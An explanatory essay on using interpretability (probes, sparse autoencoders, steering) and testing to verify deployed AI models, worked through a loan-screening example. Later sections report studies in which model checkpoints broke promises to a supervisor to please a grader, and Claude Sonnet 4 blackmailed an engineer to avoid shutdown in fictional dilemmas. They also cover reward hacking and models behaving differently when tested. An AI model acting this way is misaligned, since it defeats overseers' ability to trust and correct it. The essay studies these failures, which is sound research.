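# Interpretability as a check on deployed AI models when training cannot guarantee their behaviour

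## What is being verified, and with what tools

Interpretability is the study of how a trained machine-learning model computes its outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a model while it runs and try to use these numbers to explain its behaviour. In AI safety, developers and outside auditors use interpretability alongside behavioural tests, which give a model inputs and judge only its outputs. They need such checks because nobody writes a modern AI model line by line. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

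Suppose a bank wants to screen loan applications with a language model, a neural network that a developer has already trained on a great deal of text. The bank adapts the model to the job. Each application goes in as text that gives the applicant's income, debts, employment history and address. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and then a recommendation to approve or refuse.

### From training to use

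A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how each layer does this. During training, the bank runs old loan applications through the model, compares its recommendations with the ones the bank wanted, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The bank needs a target it can measure, perhaps whether past borrowers repaid. Such a target only stands in for what the bank wants, so a model can score well on it and still behave in ways nobody intended.

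The bank then tests the model on applications it held back from training. A broader assessment may follow before release, in which people try to provoke bad recommendations and, if they have access, look at the model's internals. After release, the bank monitors the model. It can track complaints and missed payments, and automatically check the internals each time an application comes in. If something goes wrong, investigators can run the same application through the same model again and record what happens inside.

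Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that if the bank keeps adjusting the weights after release, the earlier evaluation describes a previous version of the model rather than the one now running.

### Three meanings of "verified"

The narrowest claim is that the model behaved well on the cases tried. Suppose the bank ran the model on 5,000 old applications and found that its recommendations agreed with the repayment records and came out at similar rates across districts. These results describe the model's behaviour only on those applications.

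The bank wants to know whether the model will behave well in use. This is a prediction about the deployment distribution, meaning the range and frequency of situations the model will meet. Next year's applicants may include more self-employed people, or interest rates may double. The test results support the prediction to the extent that the test cases resemble future ones. The bank can check some of that resemblance but has to assume the rest.

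Another claim is that the model behaves well for the right reasons. Suppose that in the training data, addresses in a poor district called Eastside went together with missed payments. If income and address are closely linked in the test set, a model relying on address may give the same recommendations as one relying on income. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

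A model's reasons matter partly because knowing them helps predict its behaviour. If well-paid people start moving to Eastside, the model that relies on address will begin to refuse good borrowers, and the old test results will not have shown that this could happen. Reasons also matter in themselves wherever law or ethics rules out certain grounds for a decision, even if a model using permitted grounds would make the same recommendations. But a model can have the right reasons and still behave badly in use. For example, it can give income its proper weight but misread a payslip in an unfamiliar format.

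### What an examiner can see

Casper and colleagues sort audits by access. With black-box access, an examiner can design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the model. The examiner can inspect its weights, its activations (the lists of numbers that the layers produce while processing an input) and its gradients (how fast the output would change if a given number inside the model changed a little), and can train it further. Grey-box access lies between the two and may add only the probabilities behind each output word. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

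There is a good argument even for black-box access, the weakest kind of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum any auditor should have, on the ground that its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That holds for the inputs the auditor submits, and it assumes that the model does not respond differently when it recognises a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

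Black-box tests can reveal causes too. An examiner can submit the same application twice, changing only the address. If the recommendation changes, the address caused it, but the test doesn't show how the model used the address. The model may also infer the district from a school or an employer, in which case changing only the address might not affect the recommendation. White-box tools let the examiner look inside the model for information about the district, wherever in the application it came from.

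### Finding information: probes and sparse autoencoders

Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. In the first, an examiner starts from a human concept and looks for it inside the model, for example with a probe. In the second, the examiner breaks the model's internals into parts, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then tries to determine what each part does.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Let the loan model's have two, and let the activation for one Eastside applicant be h = (2.2, 1.6). A probe is a small classifier that an examiner trains on activations to detect a property, here "lives in Eastside". The usual linear version computes

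score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If training the probe gives w = (0.5, 1) and b = −1.7, the sum is 0.5 × 2.2 + 1 × 1.6 − 1.7 = 1.0, and the score is about 0.73. For an applicant with the same income from another district, whose activation is (1, 0), the sum is −1.2 and the score about 0.23. The probe tells the two apart, so the activation contains information about where the applicant lives.

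Probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls well established. Later layers may ignore the information. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the property it was trained to find, or may be flexible enough to find a pattern in noise. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one. If the real probe gets 90 per cent right and the random-label probe gets 85, the real probe's score is weak evidence that the representation contains the information. A probe that finds nothing may simply be too crude, so its failure does not show that the model lacks the information.

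A probe finds only what the examiner thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of concepts. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength on the given input. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. Dictionaries usually have many more features than the activation has dimensions, on the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than that in a single activation.

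Suppose the dictionary for the loan model contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The Eastside applicant's activation then equals both 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and 2.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). The strengths total 3.0 in the first sum and 3.8 in the second, so the first has the lower penalty.

A person or another model later looks at the inputs on which each feature is strongest and proposes a label: "steady income" for (1, 0), "existing debt" for (0, 1) and "Eastside" for (0.6, 0.8). The SAE therefore describes this applicant as steady income at strength 1 and Eastside at strength 2, whereas the rejected sum would have given income and debt. The procedure doesn't check which description matches what the later layers do with the activation. So an SAE gives evidence about what an activation contains, assuming that sparse sums describe it well, and each label is a hypothesis. Failing to find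 a feature for a concept also doesn't show that the model makes no use of it, because, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, the concept an examiner needs often doesn't have its own small set of features.

### Testing use: attribution and steering

Whether the district affects the decision depends on how the later layers use it. Two versions of the loan model could share their early layers, so that every applicant produces the same activation in both. Model A computes its approval score as the first number in the activation minus the second. Model B computes 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second. Both approve applicants who score 0.7 or above. The Eastside applicant scores 0.6 in Model A and is refused, but scores 0.8 in Model B and is approved.

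Attribution divides such a result among its contributors. In Model A, steady income contributes +1.0 and Eastside contributes −0.4. In Model B, income contributes +0.8 and Eastside contributes zero, because the 0.8 and the −0.6 cancel along that direction. The contributions add up exactly to the result because the later layers in these examples only multiply and add. Real layers also perform other operations, so most methods estimate the contributions. Some use gradients. For example, the saliency maps common in image analysis colour each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it. SHAP, a method common with tabular data, averages a field's contribution over many combinations of the other fields.

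An attribution score is an estimate of a causal effect, and an examiner can check it by making the change and measuring the result. Attribution to inputs does not show why an input affects the output. A high score for the address line could mean that the model penalises applicants from Eastside, or that it uses the line to determine how long the applicant has lived there, which a lender might fairly consider.

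Steering makes the change directly. The examiner replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets how far to push, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. A common way to get v is to subtract the average activation for one group of inputs from the average for a contrasting group. Here the Eastside feature will do: v = (0.6, 0.8), with α = −2. The activation becomes (2.2 − 1.2, 1.6 − 1.6) = (1, 0), the same as that of the applicant with equal income from elsewhere.

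| | Probe score for "Eastside" | Approval score | Approval score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.73 | 0.6 (refuse) | 1.0 (approve) |
| Model B | 0.73 | 0.8 (approve) | 0.8 (approve) |

An examiner who used only the probe would get the same result for both models and would have to pass both or fail both. Only the intervention distinguishes the model that counts the district against people from the one that merely carries the information. The difference between presence and use therefore matters a great deal for the claim about right reasons, but less for an alarm. If a bank wants to send certain applications to a human, a probe that reliably picks them out is useful whether or not the model acts on what the probe detects. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection on these grounds, but list evaluating a model's safety from probing results among the improper uses.

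Other interventions follow the same logic. Examiners can remove a component's contribution to test whether the behaviour needs it, or disable everything else to test whether that component is enough. They can also copy part of the model's activation from one run into another, which is called patching.

All of these methods can mislead. Suppose the examiner tries to delete the district from Model B by removing the part of the activation along the probe's direction, (0.5, 1). The activation becomes (1.12, −0.56) and the approval score jumps from 0.8 to about 1.23, because the probe's direction overlaps with one that Model B uses for debt and the deletion disturbed that too. The examiner could wrongly conclude that the district had counted heavily. If a model carries the same information along two routes, cutting one may change nothing, and the examiner could wrongly conclude that the information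 doesn't matter. A steering vector that reliably shifts the recommendation shows influence but not the mechanism, since a push along one direction can affect several features at once.

### Explanations in words

Activation explainers are language models trained to describe another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes one type, the oracle, which is trained to answer questions about them. The researchers record activations from the target model, scale them to match the size of the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in a prompt, and add them there. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question. An examiner at the bank might ask, "Where does this applicant live?" The oracle learns from questions whose answers the researchers already have, such as what instructions the target model was following or which words came just before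 those whose activations were recorded. It is not trained to express uncertainty, so it will often answer when it has little evidence.

A natural language autoencoder has a kind of built-in check. One model turns an activation into text, and a second turns the text back into an activation (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7.

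That objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The text is readable because training starts with summaries that another language model wrote and penalizes drift from their style. Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. In the loan example, "Eastside applicant, steady income" might let the second model recover (2.2, 1.6) perfectly, but it would work equally well for Model A and Model B.

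On their own, both sorts of explainer offer at most evidence that information is present. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further by editing the text, for example from "Eastside" to "Westside", turning both versions back into activations, and steering with the difference. If the recommendation changes, the steering has provided causal evidence, but only about the edited part of the text.

### Written reasoning is output

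Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. For verification, this text is part of the model's output, though it can look like a view of the inside. The model produces it word by word, just as it produces the answer, and an examiner needs only black-box access to read it.

The text has some effect on the model's output, since the model processes its earlier words when it produces later ones. But nothing ensures that the text is complete or accurate. Model A could write "refused because of the debt-to-income ratio" about an applicant who fell below the cutoff only because of their address.

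An explanation of a model's behaviour may lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches the computation that produced the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In the paper's example, a judge relies on the stated grounds for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. A loan officer who relies on a model's explanation is in much the same position.

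An examiner can catch some unfaithful reasoning with the paired applications described earlier. If changing the address flips the recommendation but the model's stated reasoning mentions only debt in both cases, that reasoning has left out something that mattered. Passing proves less, because the test covers only one omission on one pair of applications. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. White-box tools have the same problem whenever they produce an explanation in words. The label "Eastside" on an SAE feature can be plausible but wrong, just like the loan model's explanations of itself.

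## Why training cannot guarantee intended behaviour

Developers would have little use for probes, steering or any other view of a model's internals if training reliably produced the behaviour they wanted. The argument that it does not has four premises:

1. The target that training optimises is a proxy for what the developer wants.
2. Many different models score equally well on that target.
3. Some of these models behave differently from one another on new inputs.
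4. Tests reach only some of the inputs a model will meet in use.

If all four hold, two models can have the same scores in training and testing even though only one does what its developer intended. Evidence about how each model decides might then distinguish them.

### The target is a proxy

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations from a machine-learning system when they have not fully specified the problem it should solve. Their examples include a lender who wants a fair system for approving loans but cannot reduce fairness to a formula, and a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. They distinguish this incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty. An engineer who estimates a missile's position from several sensors can calculate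 how uncertain the estimate is, but nobody can calculate the error caused by a requirement missing from the specification.

The bank's target, whether past borrowers repaid, is incomplete in at least two ways. It leaves out fairness, and it covers only people the bank approved, since nobody knows whether the others would have repaid.

An incomplete target can still be a good guide until something optimises it too hard. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, and researchers now call this Goodhart's law. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example, in which a language model can give three answers to a question and the reward mixes true quality with superficial appeal:

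| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Superficial appeal | Reward (0.6 × quality + 0.4 × appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

For the two common answers, the reward is a good guide: answer 1 beats answer 2 on both reward and quality. But the rare answer 3 has the highest reward and the lowest quality. Now let the system draw several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The more it draws, the harder it optimises:

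| Answers drawn | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four draws, the system usually ends up with answer 1. With 100, it has an 87 per cent chance of drawing answer 3 at least once, and if it does, it keeps that answer. The reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

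In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model's score kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the "true" score came from another fixed model that stood in for human judges, so the result applies to deployed systems only by inference. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), large models that fail in this way learn to look good under evaluation without achieving what the developer wanted, and rarely collapse altogether.

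*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which it takes from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. A basketball team that drafts on height alone will get very tall players, but not the best ones.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the correlation.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal share a cause, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer only makes it longer.
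- Adversarial: the system manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for this and warned against extrapolating their curves to stronger ones.

How much damage optimising a proxy score does depends on how the score's errors are distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models the score as the true value plus an error, and optimisation as keeping only cases that score above a rising threshold. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, a very high score usually indicates a very good case, and optimising helps. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and the expected true value can fall as the threshold rises.

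Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the harmful outcome is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. This is a conjecture. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues observe that nobody can measure the errors without a formula for the goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more hopeful result. However little information about the goal a designer can convey, some proxy will still improve on current performance if the designer limits the agent's capabilities enough.

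### Many models fit the target equally well

Maier and colleagues list three sources of error that would remain even if the training target were perfect: the network may be unable to represent the best possible function, the training data are only a finite sample, and the search for good weights stops before it finds the best ones. The finite sample matters most here because many different models can do equally well on the same data.

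D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

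β − 1/D

so early case counts determine this difference but neither number separately. Suppose β is 0.3 and D is 10, or β is 1.2 and D is 1. Both pairs give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. With the ten-day infectious period, about 30 per cent of the population has the disease at the peak. With the one-day period, about 1.5 per cent does.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the equations they then fitted, so they knew the model had the right form. The forecast still depended heavily on the arbitrary value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

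### Models with equal scores part ways

The same researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Accuracy varied much less under some other changes, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points when the researchers altered the brightness.

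They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions did about equally well on the standard test, where their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They then measured how strongly each version associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each US occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. A developer who chose a version by its test score would have learned little about its gender associations.

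Two versions of the loan model show how this can happen. The income model approves high earners, and the address model approves everyone from outside Eastside. Suppose that of every 1,000 borrowers in the bank's records, 800 are high earners from outside Eastside and 200 are low earners from Eastside. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the high earners repay, but only 60 per cent of the low earners do. Both models approve the 800 and refuse the 200. Each makes the right decision for 760 of the borrowers it approves and 80 of those it refuses, or 84 per cent in total. A million more records of the same kind would not distinguish the models, because both would make the same decision on every record.

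The next year, 100 of the 200 Eastside applicants are high earners who have just moved in. The income model approves them and makes the right decision for 89.5 per cent of all applicants. The address model refuses them, including 95 who would have repaid, and makes the right decision for 80.5 per cent of all applicants.

The address model still sorts people smoothly, but by the wrong thing. Researchers call a similar failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent on new inputs but its behaviour serves a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the system receives a numerical reward for good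 outcomes. Only the coin brought a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

A score can hide such a failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59 per cent of levels when the coin could be anywhere. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, so the higher score is little evidence that the first agent was trying to reach the coin, even clumsily. It may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

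The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded nothing else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with an agent that earned rewards by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot showed it the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe that it was losing points at every step. It would have scored better by standing still. The paper uses "goal" only to describe the agent's behaviour and does not assume that the network represents a goal or desires to pursue it.

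More varied training often helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the designers had to know to vary the coin's position.

### Tests can miss the difference

A tester could tell the income model from the address model with one application from a high earner in Eastside. But the tester has to think of trying it, and a real application contains many details that might be correlated by accident. One reason Doshi-Velez and Kim give for wanting explanations is that no one can list every case in which a complex system may fail. Language models are harder still to test, because a model may respond to being tested and developers may train it on cases that resemble the test.

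*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that base their behaviour on what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that seeks its reward behaves just like one that follows the developer's intentions.

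The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set of documents showed models acting on the preferences, so the copies could not just imitate what they read. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

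Højmark and colleagues ran the experiment on an early and a late checkpoint, or saved version, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

| | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

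Trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or invented EU laws, later checkpoints followed the grader more often, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Results for conflicts between these other authorities changed comparatively little during training.

The evidence comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. It doesn't show that the released o3 behaved this way, but it does show that a good score can be ambiguous. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and a developer who saw only that result might have concluded that the model was fairly honest.

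Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of correcting harmful behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of such behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethical obligations lowered it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these, about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words), lowered it to about 1 per cent.

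The researchers got about the same improvement on the test with only 3 million tokens of quite different training data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. But the model trained on advice did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it elsewhere.

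Their results also show that training can shape behaviour far outside the cases it covers, which counts against reading the four premises too pessimistically. For example, the team trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. But the researchers do not fully understand why some kinds of training generalise better than others, and they say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

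### What evidence about reasons can add

If the bank had known that its model relied on address, it could have predicted the trouble with the newcomers. The main theoretical argument for using interpretability to check trained models is that it makes such predictions possible.

The argument does not show that the evidence must come from inside the model. Langosco and colleagues moved a coin and watched what the agent did. Højmark and colleagues had to retrain o3, but then judged only its outputs. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which are behavioural tests aimed at particular requirements. These methods all work best when someone already suspects what the model is relying on.

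Inspecting a model's internals could add most where nobody has such a suspicion, or where the model's outputs give no sign of what it is responding to. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that read the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. We cannot tell from the four premises whether today's tools find such things reliably.

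### Does "interpretability" name one useful property?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning, although researchers use the term as if it were almost mathematical. The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that the concept is unclear and that people mostly want interpretability as a means to goals such as fairness or reliability, which they can often pursue in other ways.

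Both points are reasonable, and even advocates concede the first. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that research on interpretability relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats "explanation" as an umbrella term and asks researchers to turn each need for information into a precise problem with its own standard of correctness. The case for inspecting trained models depends only on precise questions of this kind. For example, an examiner can ask whether a recommendation would change if the model lost its information about the applicant's district, and can test the answer by intervening on the model, without needing a general definition of interpretability.

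The objection is stronger against general claims. Calling a model "interpretable" conveys little, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions for it as an open question. Krishnan's point about other means also seems right in many cases, since Kutasov and colleagues told their models apart with behavioural tests alone. An interpretability method therefore needs a separate justification for each purpose, for example that it finds faults missed by tests that use fewer resources.

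### Medicine often works without known mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still cannot fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. Trials showed these drugs helped. Plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. London concludes that users of medical AI should care more about demonstrated accuracy than explanations.

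Doshi-Velez and Kim accept much of this. They consider explanation unnecessary where errors have no serious consequences, or where people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use. Their examples include postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Some of the evidence for underspecification also supports London's remedy. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage. Accuracy varied more between the models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital with that camera could deal with the problem by running a trial on its own images.

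The analogy with drugs is weaker for other uses of AI. A trial of aspirin helps predict its effects on future patients because their bodies work much like those of the trial patients and the drug stays the same. Developers, however, keep changing their models, and a general-purpose model is used in far more varied situations than any trial could include. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

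A good trial is probably worth more than an explanation for a narrow tool in a stable setting, if people can soon measure its results. A trial is much less adequate when the model's uses are very broad or when its reasons matter in themselves. Reasons matter in lending, for example, because a lender may refuse a loan on forbidden grounds, a problem that doesn't arise when aspirin relieves pain.

### Why not build models that people can read?

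Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 paper that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A short decision tree or a table of points needs no separate explanation, because people can follow the calculation directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) describes the technical problems of building such models well.

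Underspecification gives Rudin an extra argument. If many models predict equally well, some may be simple enough to read. If the bank found that a table awarding points for income, existing debt and payment history predicted repayment as well as its language model, it would have little reason to use the language model for this decision. The table would still have an imperfect target, but a loan officer could see exactly what it counted and object.

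This is good advice for many decisions based on a few well-defined facts, but it doesn't cover everything people now use AI for. Nobody has built a model whose calculation a person can read and that writes software or holds a conversation as well as the best language models. Rudin and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes separating the concepts inside a neural network, even partially, without labels.

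In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose that developers design networks with separate modules and sparse representations, which auditors can examine more easily. They accept that this may reduce raw capacity. Such designs could help with future models, but an auditor assessing a language model already in use must work with the network its developer built.

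## What tests and inspection can prove in principle

An auditor can run a finished model on as many inputs as time allows and, with white-box access, can also study its weights and activations. There are mathematical limits to what either method can establish, even if the auditor makes no mistakes.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. An auditor picks n of these inputs independently and at random. Each test has a probability of 1 − p of showing no failure, so the probability that all n come out clean is

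(1 − p)ⁿ

A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that gives a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to the statistical rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures in n tests can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

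Ten thousand clean tests therefore give an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the auditor cannot tell from these tests. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the auditor would need 300 million clean tests.

The same 10,000 tests would reassure a bank that screens 1,000 applications a month, because even at the bound it would expect only about one failure every three months.

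The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the rate of recognised failures is p/2, and the bound on p doubles to 6/n.

### Test cases are rarely a sample of future use

The derivation requires the auditor to draw test cases from the deployment distribution. Auditors usually cannot do this, because nobody can sample next year's inputs. Instead, they write their own cases or take them from published benchmarks or past records.

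The address model, which refuses everyone from Eastside, shows how badly the bound can fail. An auditor searches 10,000 old applications for high earners refused because of their address and finds none, so the rule of three gives a bound of 0.03 per cent. The next year, high earners from Eastside make up 10 per cent of applicants and the model refuses them all, so the true failure rate is more than 300 times the bound.

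By contrast, auditors who try to provoke failures use test cases that are harder than ordinary use. If a model passes them all, that may be stronger evidence than the rule implies, but nobody can calculate how much stronger. Determined users may also try harder than the auditors did to provoke failures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Even with the right inputs, one test per input can mislead, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that developers had trained to refuse them. They compared the single answer that each model gives when it always picks the likeliest next word with 10,000 randomly sampled answers:

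| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and some of the hits may be its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, these errors alone would produce a hit for about 63 per cent of requests. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, so the general pattern is probably real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

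Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by steering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the steering. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the steered model gives it once in 10. Each time the steered model gives that answer, it counts as 0.001 of a failure, the ratio of the two probabilities. The answer should appear about 50 times in 500 samples from the steered model, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000.

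This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimate will usually be too low if the original model fails in ways that the steered model seldom does. The researchers also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

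### Forecasting failures from the riskiest inputs

The rule of three counts every clean test equally, although some inputs may have come much closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular bad behaviour. They then extrapolate from how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases.

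Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its previous size. If every further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
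| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
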